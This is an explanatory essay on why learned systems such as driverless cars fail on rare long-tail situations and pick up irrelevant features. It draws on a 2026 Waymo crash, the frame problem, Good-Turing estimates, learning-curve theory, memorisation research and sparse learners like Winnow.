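# Why machine-learning systems fail on rare exceptions and struggle to learn which inputs to ignore

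## What long-tail exceptions are, and what it means to ignore an input

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. Engineers collect data, such as labeled photographs or recordings of people driving, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples. The software works best in situations that resemble many of those examples, but the world has a very large number of unusual situations, and most of them are not in any data set. Data sets also seldom indicate which parts of an example bear on the right answer, so the training procedure has to determine from the examples alone what the model should use and what it should ignore.

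A crash on 8 May 2026 illustrates both difficulties. A driverless taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, approached a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. It stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news site's summary of the company's regulatory filing, gives the fullest account. Waymo's statement, relayed by Reuters in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, agrees in outline. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian report on the same filing, remarked that a human driver goes on obeying the officer even when a truck passes between them.

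Officers directing traffic belong to the *long tail* of driving, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a real share of what a car encounters. If ten thousand kinds of odd event each occur once in ten million miles, a car encounters one every thousand miles on average, and it is usually a kind the car has not encountered before. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares a learning system to someone who studies a million Powerball tickets to find out what the lottery pays. The most important outcome, the grand prize, has odds of 1 in 292,201,338 per ticket, so the sample has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of including it.

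An *edge case* is an unusual situation that a system's makers neither built nor trained it to handle, though people often dispute whether a given event is one. An input is *out-of-distribution* when it comes from conditions that differ from those that produced the training data. Koopman pictures data from dry roads and data from wet roads as two clusters of points. A damp road lies between the clusters, and a model may treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen road lies far outside both, so the model has nothing to extrapolate from. An input can also be rare without being out-of-distribution. Oil on a dry road, for example, is part of the same ordinary driving that produced the data, and is missing from the sample only because it happens so seldom.

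An edge case can consist entirely of ordinary things. Any decent set of driving data contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. Koopman asks what a car should do when a person stands with one hand on a pole that carries a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Both scenes contain the same objects, and the right action depends on whether the pole is permanently fixed or hand-held.

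Most of what the cameras record in either scene is *irrelevant input*, which carries no information about the right answer, such as the shopfronts, the clouds and the make of the parked cars. A *spurious feature* causes more trouble because it correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it, so the correlation may not hold elsewhere. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently included no rain or construction zones, and therefore few yellow coats. Koopman describes the result as a system that treated anything yellow as a road sign.

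Deleting colour from the input would be a poor solution because some decisions need it. A yellow jacket is irrelevant to whether the thing ahead is a person, but high-visibility clothing is one of the clues Koopman recommends for judging whether the person with the sign is a road worker. Ignoring inputs is hard because their relevance depends on the decision and the setting.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold between them

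The undetected person in yellow is a *miss*, a failure to react to something that matters. A *false alarm* is a reaction to something that doesn't matter. Koopman gives the example of a student wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it. A car that stops mid-block for the shirt has produced a false alarm. If the car's software detects the sign and therefore disregards the pedestrian, it has produced a miss.

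Detection software usually gives each object a score, and a threshold turns the score into an action. Suppose the score is the estimated probability *p* that the object ahead is one the car must not hit. Let *M* be the harm from a miss and *F* the harm from a needless stop. Driving on has an expected harm of *pM*, and braking has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*, so braking is better when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If we count hitting a person as ten thousand times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever *p* is above roughly 0.01 per cent.

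A car that brakes whenever the chance of a solid obstacle exceeds 0.01 per cent will brake for a plastic bag even if its model assigns a 99 per cent probability to the bag being harmless, because the remaining 1 per cent is a hundred times the threshold. Such false alarms add up because harmless objects far outnumber dangerous ones. In an invented but plausible stretch of driving, a car meets a thousand harmless objects and one real hazard. A detector that catches 99 per cent of hazards and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless objects will cause about fifty needless stops for the one that was needed. Passengers would not put up with such a car, and the drivers behind would run into it. Raising the threshold prevents the needless braking, but it also makes the car discount odd-looking objects, and sooner or later one of them will be a person in an unusual posture or costume.

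Moving the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the model has to give bags and people scores that overlap less. This is hardest for rare objects, because the model was trained on few or no examples of them. Koopman adds that machine-learning systems tend to be over-confident on edge cases. When that happens, the score itself is wrong, and changing the threshold can't correct it.

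### How a driverless car turns images into actions

Engineers have traditionally built the software in stages. *Perception* takes data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and produces a list of objects and their positions and types. *Prediction* estimates where each object will go in the next few seconds. *Planning* chooses a path and a speed, which a controller converts into steering and braking. Each stage passes on only a summary, so choosing what goes into the summary also means choosing what later stages will ignore. If the perception stage drops an officer from its list when a truck passes in front, the planner no longer has the input that kept the car waiting, unless some part of the system has stored the officer's order.

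An *end-to-end model* replaces the stages with one learned model that goes from sensor data to driving actions, so nobody has to decide in advance which summary the planner needs. Koopman thinks this makes sophisticated behaviour easier to achieve with less initial engineering. He also suspects, though he calls this speculation, that bad behaviour is harder to remove from such a model, because engineers must work out which new training data would change it.

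Much of this learning is *imitation learning*, in which engineers train a system to copy the recorded actions of an expert, such as a human driver. The recording pairs what the sensors registered at each moment, *o*, with what the driver did, *a*. Engineers use it to train a *policy* π, a rule that turns observations into actions, so that π(*o*) differs as little as possible from *a* on average over all the pairs. The recording includes the driver's braking and the whole scene around it, but not the reason the driver braked. A policy can therefore come to rely on something that merely accompanied the braking, an error that researchers call *causal confusion*.

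### The frame problem

Researchers faced the question of what to ignore decades earlier, in programs that did not learn. In the AI of the 1960s, a programmer wrote facts and rules as logical formulas, and the program deduced what would follow from an action. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two founders of this approach, posed the *frame problem* in 1969. McCarthy's notes, *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), define it as the problem of avoiding having to state everything that an action leaves unchanged.

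*The Frame Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two rules: after someone paints an object a colour, it has that colour, and after someone moves an object to a place, it is in that place. Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object in the garden is blue, but the rules imply only that it is in the garden, because they leave open whether moving it changed its colour. The programmer can add "frame axioms", which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. But *M* kinds of action and *N* properties require almost *M* × *N* of these axioms, so a hundred actions and a thousand properties require nearly a hundred thousand.

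A far shorter alternative is to assume by default that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express this default, because the default has an open-ended set of exceptions and in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. For example, moving an object normally leaves its color unchanged, but someone might move it into a pot of paint. This is a long-tail exception. No programmer would think to list it, so the rule has to work without a list of exceptions and still not apply when one occurs. Logicians developed "non-monotonic" systems, in which new information can lead to a conclusion being withdrawn, and the encyclopedia entry describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

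Philosophers took up a wider version of the problem, and its best-known form is a story about three robots in Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). The first robot, R1, has its spare battery in a room with a time bomb. R1 finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 has this fact stored, but its program never infers that the bomb will come along. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The designers teach the next robot, R2D1, to tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones and to ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits motionless outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications one by one to a list of things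 to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

R2D1 classifies correctly but still fails, because it has to examine each item before it can dismiss it. Dennett concludes that a robot needs a design that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows". He borrows a point from Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of the field, to show why adding rules to a deductive system cannot achieve this. An axiom about relevance leaves all the existing conclusions in place and adds more, stating which conclusions are irrelevant.

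On Dennett's account, better knowledge would not solve the robots' problem either. He supposes that R1D1 has the exact probability of every effect of its action: 0.7864 that the wheels make an audible noise, 0.999996 that the room contains no live elephants, 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon as it moves. The robot still has to find the probability that matters before time runs out. The philosopher James Fetzer treated the frame problem not as a separate problem but as a case of the old problem of induction, which asks what justifies any inference about the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls his view highly controversial.

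Restricting attention to what is relevant is difficult because relevance depends on the task. A robot taking a cup from a cupboard needs to register that the cup can now be filled if it is making tea, but that a patch of shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, saw a regress in this, because a program needs the context to pick out the relevant features and needs relevant features to recognise the context. One reply is that people overlook consequences too, so a machine may use a rough cut-off. Jerry Fodor, who thought the problem went as deep as rationality itself, answered that this leaves open where the cut-off should be. Fast search does not solve the problem either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone has decided to search for those words.

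### What learning from data was expected to change

One proposal of the 1970s and 1980s was to store stereotypes of common situations, each specifying what to pay attention to. Dennett objected that such systems do well when a situation fits their stereotypes but cannot recover from their mistakes when it doesn't. A designer then has to add a provision for each exception as it comes up. Dennett thought these systems would keep behaving like insects until they could learn from their errors without a designer's help.

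Learning from data offered a way to remove both the hand-written provisions and R2D1's list. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current systems, multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds up the results and passes them on through many layers. An input whose weight is close to zero has almost no effect on the output, and the network spends no extra time dismissing it. Many recent models also contain an "attention" mechanism, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes as combining information from all parts of a text with weights that reflect relevance in that context. A word can count heavily in one sentence and hardly at all in another without a programmer writing a rule about it. This achieves much of what Dennett asked for and deals directly with the time pressure that defeated his robots.

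That still leaves the question of whether the system ignores the right things. Its weights come from the training examples, and Millière and Buckner warn that a model can succeed by using superficial patterns that happen to correlate with correct answers. Some philosophers have argued that the frame problem also arises for learning systems. In a driverless car, at least, what the system ignores now depends on the training data instead of a programmer's rules, which makes it harder to inspect.

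Ordinary driving data are poor at exposing this kind of mistake because the features usually agree. A red light, a stationary queue and a stream of crossing cars occur together, so a policy that relied on any one of them would mostly stop at the right moments. When an officer waves the queue through a red light, these features no longer agree. They disagree in a different way when the person waving is a bystander with no authority, a case Hogan raises in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Rare cases are often ones in which features that normally occur together do not, and the car's behaviour then depends on which of them it learned to rely on in training.

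The crash of 8 May fits the pattern, though it cannot prove what happened inside the software, and the AutoSpies suggestion that the car "apparently forgot" the order is a guess. A car might have learned to wait while an officer's raised hand is in view, or to wait until the officer waves it on. Suppose the officer stays visible throughout 9,990 of every 10,000 recorded waits. Both rules lead to the same action in those waits, so the first rule, which is wrong, scores 99.9 per cent. The rules differ only in the ten waits in which something passes in front of the officer, and a data set of 300 waits would more likely than not contain no wait of that kind.

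## Theory: why rare cases take so much data to learn

An event that happens in one of every thousand hours of driving takes about a thousand hours, on average, to record once. Nobody has a complete list of such events, and a long tail always has rarer ones, so developers can't know how long to record to capture every event that matters. A more useful quantity than the frequency of the rarest event is the *missing mass*, the total probability of all the kinds of event that have not yet come up. It equals the chance that the next event will be of a new kind.

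### Estimating the chance of something new

The Good-Turing estimate gives the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If a fleet logs 500 odd events and 60 of them are the only one of their kind, the estimate is 60/500, so the next odd event has about a 12 per cent chance of being something new. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) analyses the estimate's accuracy.

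To see why this works, suppose one kind of event has probability *p*. The chance that it is absent from *n* observations and then appears in the next one is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in *n* observations is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by *n* gives its average contribution to the share of one-off events, *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The two results differ only by a factor of 1 − *p*, which is almost 1 for anything rare. When both are summed over all kinds of event, the share of one-off events is therefore, on average, very close to the missing mass.

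The answer depends on what counts as a kind. A log will contain many more one-off events if animals on the road are recorded by species and posture than if they are all recorded as "animal". Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, had to decide this for AI coding agents. They used a language model to pick out and describe the failures in 5,001 recorded sessions, and grouped the descriptions into 538 kinds. They then calculated how long a developer would have to test before being 95 per cent confident that the next session had less than a 10 per cent chance of showing a new kind of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average, though 10 per cent would be a very loose target for a car. Their method lets the developer check the bound after every session and stop as soon as it is low enough, whereas an ordinary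 Good-Turing bound holds only for a number of sessions fixed in advance.

A single example may also be too little to learn from, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations that appear in the data, but fewer times than a chosen minimum.

### How fast the missing mass shrinks

If all kinds of event were equally common, more data would soon solve the problem. With a thousand equally likely kinds, the missing mass is 37 per cent after a thousand observations and less than 0.005 per cent after ten thousand.

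Many real collections are much more lopsided. The frequencies of words in a text, for instance, roughly follow a *Zipf distribution*, in which the *i*-th commonest kind has a probability proportional to *i* to the power −β. When β is 2, the tenth commonest kind is a hundredth as common as the commonest. When β is 1.25, it is still about an eighteenth as common, and more of the total probability lies far down the list. A smaller β therefore means a heavier tail. (β has to be above 1, or the probabilities on an endless list would not add up to a finite total.)

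*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyzes how rare cases affect about the simplest learner possible, one that stores every case it encounters with the right answer and never forgets. It fails only on cases it has not seen, so its error rate is the total probability of those cases, called the missing mass.

After *n* observations, kinds with a probability well above 1/*n* have almost certainly appeared, and kinds with a probability well below 1/*n* almost certainly have not. The boundary lies near the rank *i* where *i*^(−β) = 1/*n*, so *i* is about *n*^(1/β). The total probability of all kinds beyond rank *i* shrinks as *i*^(−(β − 1)). Substituting *n*^(1/β) for *i* gives the rate of improvement, with the missing mass shrinking as *n*^(−(β − 1)/β).

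At β = 2 the exponent is 0.5, so ten times as much data divides the missing mass by about 3.2. At β = 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, and the same increase divides it by only about 1.6. Cutting the missing mass tenfold would take 100 times as much data for the lighter tail (β = 2) and 100,000 times as much for the heavier one (β = 1.25).

### Noise from common cases

Hutter's learner has an unrealistic advantage because it needs to see a case only once. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues that a neural network does considerably worse because the common cases interfere with what it learns from the rare ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua work at Mobileye, which develops driving systems.

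*Stochastic gradient descent*, the standard training procedure, takes one training example at a time, or a small batch, and slightly adjusts the network's weights towards a better answer for that example. Many common driving scenes have more than one right answer. At a fork, a driver may have good reason to go either way, but a recording contains only the way the driver went. Even if the network already gives each direction the correct probability of one half, a recording of a left turn will shift its prediction to the left, and the next recording may shift it back.

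Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua build an artificial data set with this property. Nine out of ten examples are of one common type, and each of these gets one of two labels by coin toss. The rest are rare cases whose probabilities follow a Zipf distribution, each with one fixed label. The network has a single hidden layer of units between the input and the output.

A rare case of probability *p* appears about *pT* times in *T* training steps. Each appearance pushes the relevant weights in the same direction, so the signal grows in proportion to *pT*. Common examples push the weights in random directions. These pushes mostly cancel, but their sum still grows as √*T*, as in a random walk. The rare case depends on a single direction in the *d*-dimensional input space, and only about 1/√*d* of each random push falls along that direction, so the accumulated noise is about √(*T*/*d*).

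The signal-to-noise ratio is *p*√(*Td*). The network can learn the case reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, which takes at least 1/(*dp*²) steps. A case that is half as common therefore needs four times as much training.

The last step is to apply this to the whole tail. If the network has learned everything down to rank *i*, its remaining error is the probability beyond that rank, proportional to *i* to the power −(β − 1), and the next case it has to learn has a probability proportional to *i* to the power −β. Combining these with the 1/(*dp*²) requirement makes the error fall as *T* to the power −(β − 1)/(2β). This exponent is exactly half of Hutter's, and halving the exponent squares the factor by which the data must grow:

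| | β = 1.25 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hutter's learner: exponent | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Hutter's learner: data needed to cut the error tenfold | 100,000 times | 100 times |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's network: exponent | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's network: data needed to cut the error tenfold | 10 billion times | 10,000 times |

The noise slows learning only for cases rarer than 1/*d*. With a thousand dimensions, a case that makes up one example in a hundred takes about a hundred steps to appear, while the noise formula gives only ten, so the noise doesn't slow learning. A case that makes up one example in a million takes a million steps to appear and a billion to rise above the noise. Many of the rare situations in driving are probably rare enough for noise to slow learning, if the rest of the argument holds.

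### How far the argument carries over to driving

One step in the derivation is weaker than it looks. The post's appendix describes a set of weights that solves the artificial task. With these weights, the hidden units that handle rare cases stay off for every common example. An example that leaves a unit off does not update it, so the random nudges can affect these units only earlier in training, before they have specialised. The appendix does not calculate how long that phase lasts, and the post reports no training runs that would show the predicted slowdown. A companion post, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), *Driving The Long Tail*, presents the result as rigorously proved, but the result is better described as a plausible estimate. They also suggest that deeper networks would do even worse, which they label a conjecture.

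The labels of the rare cases matter more, because Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow them to be arbitrary, even random, so nothing the network learns about one rare case can help it with another. Hutter's learner has the same limitation by design. Real rare cases, however, have a lot in common with ordinary ones. A motorcyclist lying in the road still has a helmet, arms and legs, and a model that has learned to recognise these from thousands of upright people can reuse some of what it has learned.

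*Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2022) argues from a theoretical model that features learned from common subcategories help to classify examples from rare ones, and that a method that learns no features cannot generalise on long-tailed data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) similarly assumes that each example combines a few features, some of them rare. A model that has memorised a rare feature in one setting may then handle it in combinations it has never seen.

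Shared structure does not necessarily remove the slow rate. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) generated artificial data with a grammar that expands each label into symbols, and each symbol into further symbols, until it produces a string. A network that has learned the rules can label strings that were never in its training data. Some rules were much rarer than others, following a Zipf distribution. When the task was to name the label, the error still fell with Hutter's exponent, (β − 1)/β, after a long initial phase, and experiments with image-style networks matched this prediction. When the task was to predict the next symbol, the structure of the grammar set the exponent and the Zipf distribution affected only the details. Rare pieces can therefore still limit a learner that generalises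 well, but whether they do depends on the task, and nobody has shown which of these tasks driving resembles.

Sharing can also do harm, as it apparently did when the perception system in Koopman's example treated yellow coats like road signs.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their theory with evidence from language models. They cite the "Chinchilla law", a formula for how such models improve with more data, and put its exponent below 0.1. At 0.1, cutting the error from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand would take 10²⁰ times as much data. The attribution appears to be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained the Chinchilla model and published the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, with a fitted data exponent of about 0.28. An exponent of about 0.095 comes from an earlier paper by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

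The gap arises partly because the formulas measure different things. Hoffmann and colleagues included a constant for the unpredictability of text that no amount of data can remove, so their exponent describes how fast the remaining loss shrinks. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss without such a constant. The Mobileye argument concerns mistakes that a learner could in principle stop making, so Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.28 is the closer comparison. At that rate, the same hundredfold improvement takes about 14 million times as much data, which is still far out of reach but much less than 10²⁰ times. Both formulas describe how well a model predicts text, and driving models have their own scaling curves.

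The value β = 1.25 has no independent support either. It is the value that makes the Mobileye formula produce 0.1, and the posts include no count of road events. The formula would need a β of about 2.3, which means a much lighter tail, to produce 0.28.

Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It competes with companies that rely on end-to-end learning from large amounts of data, and both posts lead up to Meteor, its in-house tool for finding kinds of failure and training on them. That doesn't make the mathematics wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the assumptions. The random labels, the choice of β and the exponent from language models all make plain data collection look worse.

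A simpler observation in the companion post holds without any of these assumptions. Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples. If a model fails every time it encounters a fallen motorcyclist, and such scenes have probability *p*, the failure adds only an amount of order *p* to the average. Correcting it would therefore barely reduce the average loss, however serious the failure would be on the road.

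### Memorising a single example

When a rare case appears only once in the training data, the learner must either rely on that one example or disregard it. The best image classifiers fit nearly all of their training data, including examples with wrong labels. Textbook theory recommended caution about fitting every example, because some are outliers or mistakes, and a model that fits them all may do worse on new cases.

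Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) showed that memorizing the labels of single examples can be the right thing to do when the data has a long tail. The paper treats a class such as "bird" as a mixture of many subpopulations, for example a certain species photographed from below against the sky. In a long-tailed mixture, many subpopulations contribute exactly one example to a data set of *n* examples. If such an example comes from a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/*n*, about one more like it will turn up in the next *n* cases, and a model that has memorized the label will get it right. If the subpopulation is so rare that nothing like the example will turn up again, memorizing its label does not help.

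From a single example, a learner cannot tell whether a subpopulation makes up about 1/*n* of all cases, where *n* is the number of training examples, or is much rarer. In a long-tailed distribution, the subpopulations with frequencies near 1/*n* add up to a substantial share of all cases, so ignoring them causes many errors. The learner can only get them right by memorising every one-off example, including the useless ones. Feldman counts a label as memorised when a model trained on the full data set gives that label, but a model trained without that example probably would not.

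Feldman gives an example with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the probability of the *i*-th subpopulation is proportional to 1/*i*. About 17 per cent of the training examples are the only one from their subpopulation. By the Good-Turing estimate, the missing mass, which is the share of new cases from subpopulations absent from the training data, is therefore also about 17 per cent. Even the best possible learner has to guess on these cases. With ten equally common classes it will guess wrong nine times out of ten, which accounts for the minimum error of about 15 per cent that Feldman reports. A learner that does not fit the training examples that are alone in their subpopulation has an error about 7 percentage points above this minimum.

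Some experimental results agree with the theory. Privacy-protecting training methods limit how much a model can depend on any single example, and Feldman cites an experiment in which this lowered accuracy from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on photographs of house numbers. On handwritten digits, which vary less, accuracy fell only from 99.2 to 98 per cent. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later identified memorised examples in standard image collections. Models trained without them were significantly less accurate. Some of the memorised examples were unusual but correct, while others were outliers or had the wrong label.

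That mixture is a problem for anyone who trains on rare cases. When one photograph out of hundreds of similar ones has the wrong label, the others outweigh it, but nothing outweighs a wrong label on a one-off example. For example, a set of driving recordings might contain a single scene in which the driver goes through a red light while a man stands at the kerb with his arm raised. The man may be a plain-clothes officer waving the driver on, which would make the scene exactly the kind of example that developers need. Or he may be hailing a taxi while the driver runs the light. The image and the recorded action could be the same in both cases.

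Feldman's result allows for wrong labels, provided the label in the data is still more likely to be right than any other. In that case the learner should memorise the scene, even though some of what it memorises will be false. But his calculation counts every mistake equally. In driving, a false memory that sends a car through a red light does far more harm than a correct one does good by sparing a car a short wait, so memorising some examples could do more harm than good.

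Deliberately training on failures increases the risk from mislabeled examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that *boosting*, a classical method that repeatedly retrains on whatever the previous model got wrong, gives these examples more and more weight, because a good model's answers keep counting as errors when the labels are wrong. They warn that a single mislabeled example can derail the procedure.

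### Test miles and the supply of surprises

Rarity also limits how much a developer can establish by testing. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Their benchmark was the American death rate in 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

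The test requires the fewest miles if nobody dies. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without a death is *e* to the power −*rm*. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the cars are no worse than the benchmark, a developer has to drive far enough without a death that cars at the benchmark rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. That means *rm* must be about 3, so at the benchmark rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars must drive about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

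Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes even more driving, in some cases hundreds of billions of miles by Kalra and Paddock's estimates. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's larger figures, including 5 billion miles to show a 20 per cent improvement, because they use the bell-shaped normal distribution as an approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure does not use that approximation, but it assumes that the software and the driving conditions stay the same throughout, and in practice both change. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, note that developers could hardly repeat a full campaign of road tests for every software update.

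Developers also fix the failures they find during testing. How much this helps depends on the shape of the tail, as Koopman (2018) shows with a comparison in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the developer will encounter every kind about ten times and can, with luck, fix them all. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the overall rate is the same, but the test will reveal only about 1 per cent of the kinds. Even if the developer fixes all of those perfectly, the car will still meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

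Both test campaigns would produce about a thousand surprises, so the developer cannot use the total to tell which situation applies, but can use the Good-Turing estimate. With 100 kinds, almost every surprise in the log would be of a kind that appeared more than once, and the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the thousand surprises would be the only one of their kind in the log, and the estimate would be 99 per cent.

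The true distribution on the road is probably less uniform than either example, with some frequent surprises and many rarer ones. Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. If surprises follow a Zipf distribution, a developer who permanently fixes each kind the first time it appears is like Hutter's learner. At β = 1.25, ten times as many test miles would then reduce the rate of surprises by a factor of about 1.6. This is why Koopman warns in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never reach acceptable safety. He recommends that cars also be able to detect when they face something new.

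Simulation adds miles much more cheaply, but it does not necessarily add new kinds of event. Koopman and Wagner consider a developer with 10 billion simulated miles based on 100 million miles of road recordings. An event that occurs once per 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from those recordings, and the simulator will then lack it unless an engineer thinks of adding it. Many such missing events could together occur more often than once per 100 million miles, which is the rate of fatal crashes that the developer is trying to achieve. The same difficulty affects safety standards, which concentrate on hazards that engineers have specifically identified (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*).

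Koopman's arithmetic, like Hutter's learner and the Mobileye network, assumes that learning from one kind of surprise doesn't help with the others. If each of the thousand fixes also eliminated fifty related kinds, with no overlap, half of the 100,000 kinds would disappear and the car would go two million miles between surprises. The arithmetic could also be too optimistic, because retraining may not fix even the failure it targets, as Koopman has since warned.

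## Theory: why training data does not show which inputs matter

Retraining on a rare failure may not correct it, because a few examples seldom show which of their many features determined the right answer. Suppose a data set contains 20 scenes of a person with one hand on a stop-sign pole. In about half of them, the pole was fixed in the ground and the driver soon drove on, while in the rest a road worker held the pole and the driver waited. Each scene also has ten million yes/no features that are unrelated to the right answer, such as whether a certain patch of sky is bright, and each feature's value is random, with even odds of yes or no.

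A feature set by coin toss matches the right answer in one scene with probability 1/2, and in all 20 scenes with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Among ten million such features, about ten will therefore match perfectly by luck, and nothing in the 20 scenes distinguishes them from the feature that matters. Each additional scene rules out about half of those that remain, so the expected number falls to about 0.01 with 30 scenes and is practically zero with 1,000. In a common situation, the data alone are therefore enough to rule out irrelevant features, but in a rare one, some of them still match the right answer every time.

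Real features are less independent than this. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so ten million pixels give far fewer than ten million separate chances of a lucky match. But a network can combine features. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs, and a rule such as "wait if exactly one of these two is present" also has a one-in-a-million chance of fitting all 20 scenes. About 48 million of these rules would fit, and it would take 46 scenes to bring the expected number below one.

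### Learners that cope with irrelevant inputs

The same arithmetic is also encouraging, because doubling the number of irrelevant features requires only one more example. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) describes a learner that achieves this. The learner lists every candidate rule, predicts whatever the majority of the remaining rules predict, and removes the rules that were wrong. Each mistake removes at least half the list, so with ten million one-feature rules the learner can make at most 23 mistakes. But when rules combine several features, the list soon becomes too long to store.

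Littlestone's own algorithm, Winnow, does nearly as well without a list. It assumes that *k* of the *n* features are relevant and that the right answer is "yes" whenever at least one of those *k* is present. Every feature starts with a weight of 1. Winnow adds up the weights of the features that are present and answers "yes" if the total exceeds *n*/2. It changes the weights only after a mistake. If it wrongly answered "no", it doubles the weight of every feature that was present, and if it wrongly answered "yes", it sets those weights to zero.

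A wrong "yes" can happen only when no relevant feature is present, so a relevant feature never loses its weight. Each wrong "no" doubles the weight of at least one relevant feature, and after about log₂ *n* doublings that weight exceeds the threshold on its own. Winnow can therefore give at most *k* log₂ *n* wrong "no" answers. The sum of all the weights starts at *n*. Each wrong "no" adds at most *n*/2 to it, and each wrong "yes" removes at least *n*/2. The wrong "yes" answers can therefore outnumber the wrong "no" answers by at most two, so Winnow makes at most 2*k* log₂ *n* + 2 mistakes in total.

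Winnow makes at most 21 mistakes when only one of a thousand features is relevant, and at most 48 when only one of ten million is. The older perceptron algorithm adds to its weights instead of multiplying them, and Littlestone cites experiments in which its mistakes grew in proportion to the number of irrelevant features.

Littlestone's bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them. Littlestone points out that an adversary could repeat one example many times before presenting a new one. A long tail of rare cases has a similar effect without an adversary. Ordinary scenes fill most of the record, and even 48 mistakes on a case that comes up once in a million miles would be spread over at least tens of millions of miles.

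Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studied the problem for logistic regression, a standard model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. With few examples and many inputs, such a model would fit coincidences in the data, so engineers add *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 regularisation penalises the sum of their squares. The two differ most near zero, where reducing a weight from 0.1 to 0 lowers the L1 penalty by 0.1 but the L2 penalty by only 0.01. L1 therefore sets most weights to exactly zero, while L2 leaves many small ones.

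Ng proved that with L1 the number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs, whereas with L2 it can grow in direct proportion to that number. When the number of irrelevant inputs rises from a thousand to ten million, it grows by a factor of 10,000, but its logarithm grows by a factor of only about 2.3. In a test with 100 training examples and one relevant input, Ng increased the total number of inputs to 1,000. The L1 model's error hardly changed, while the L2 model's approached 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

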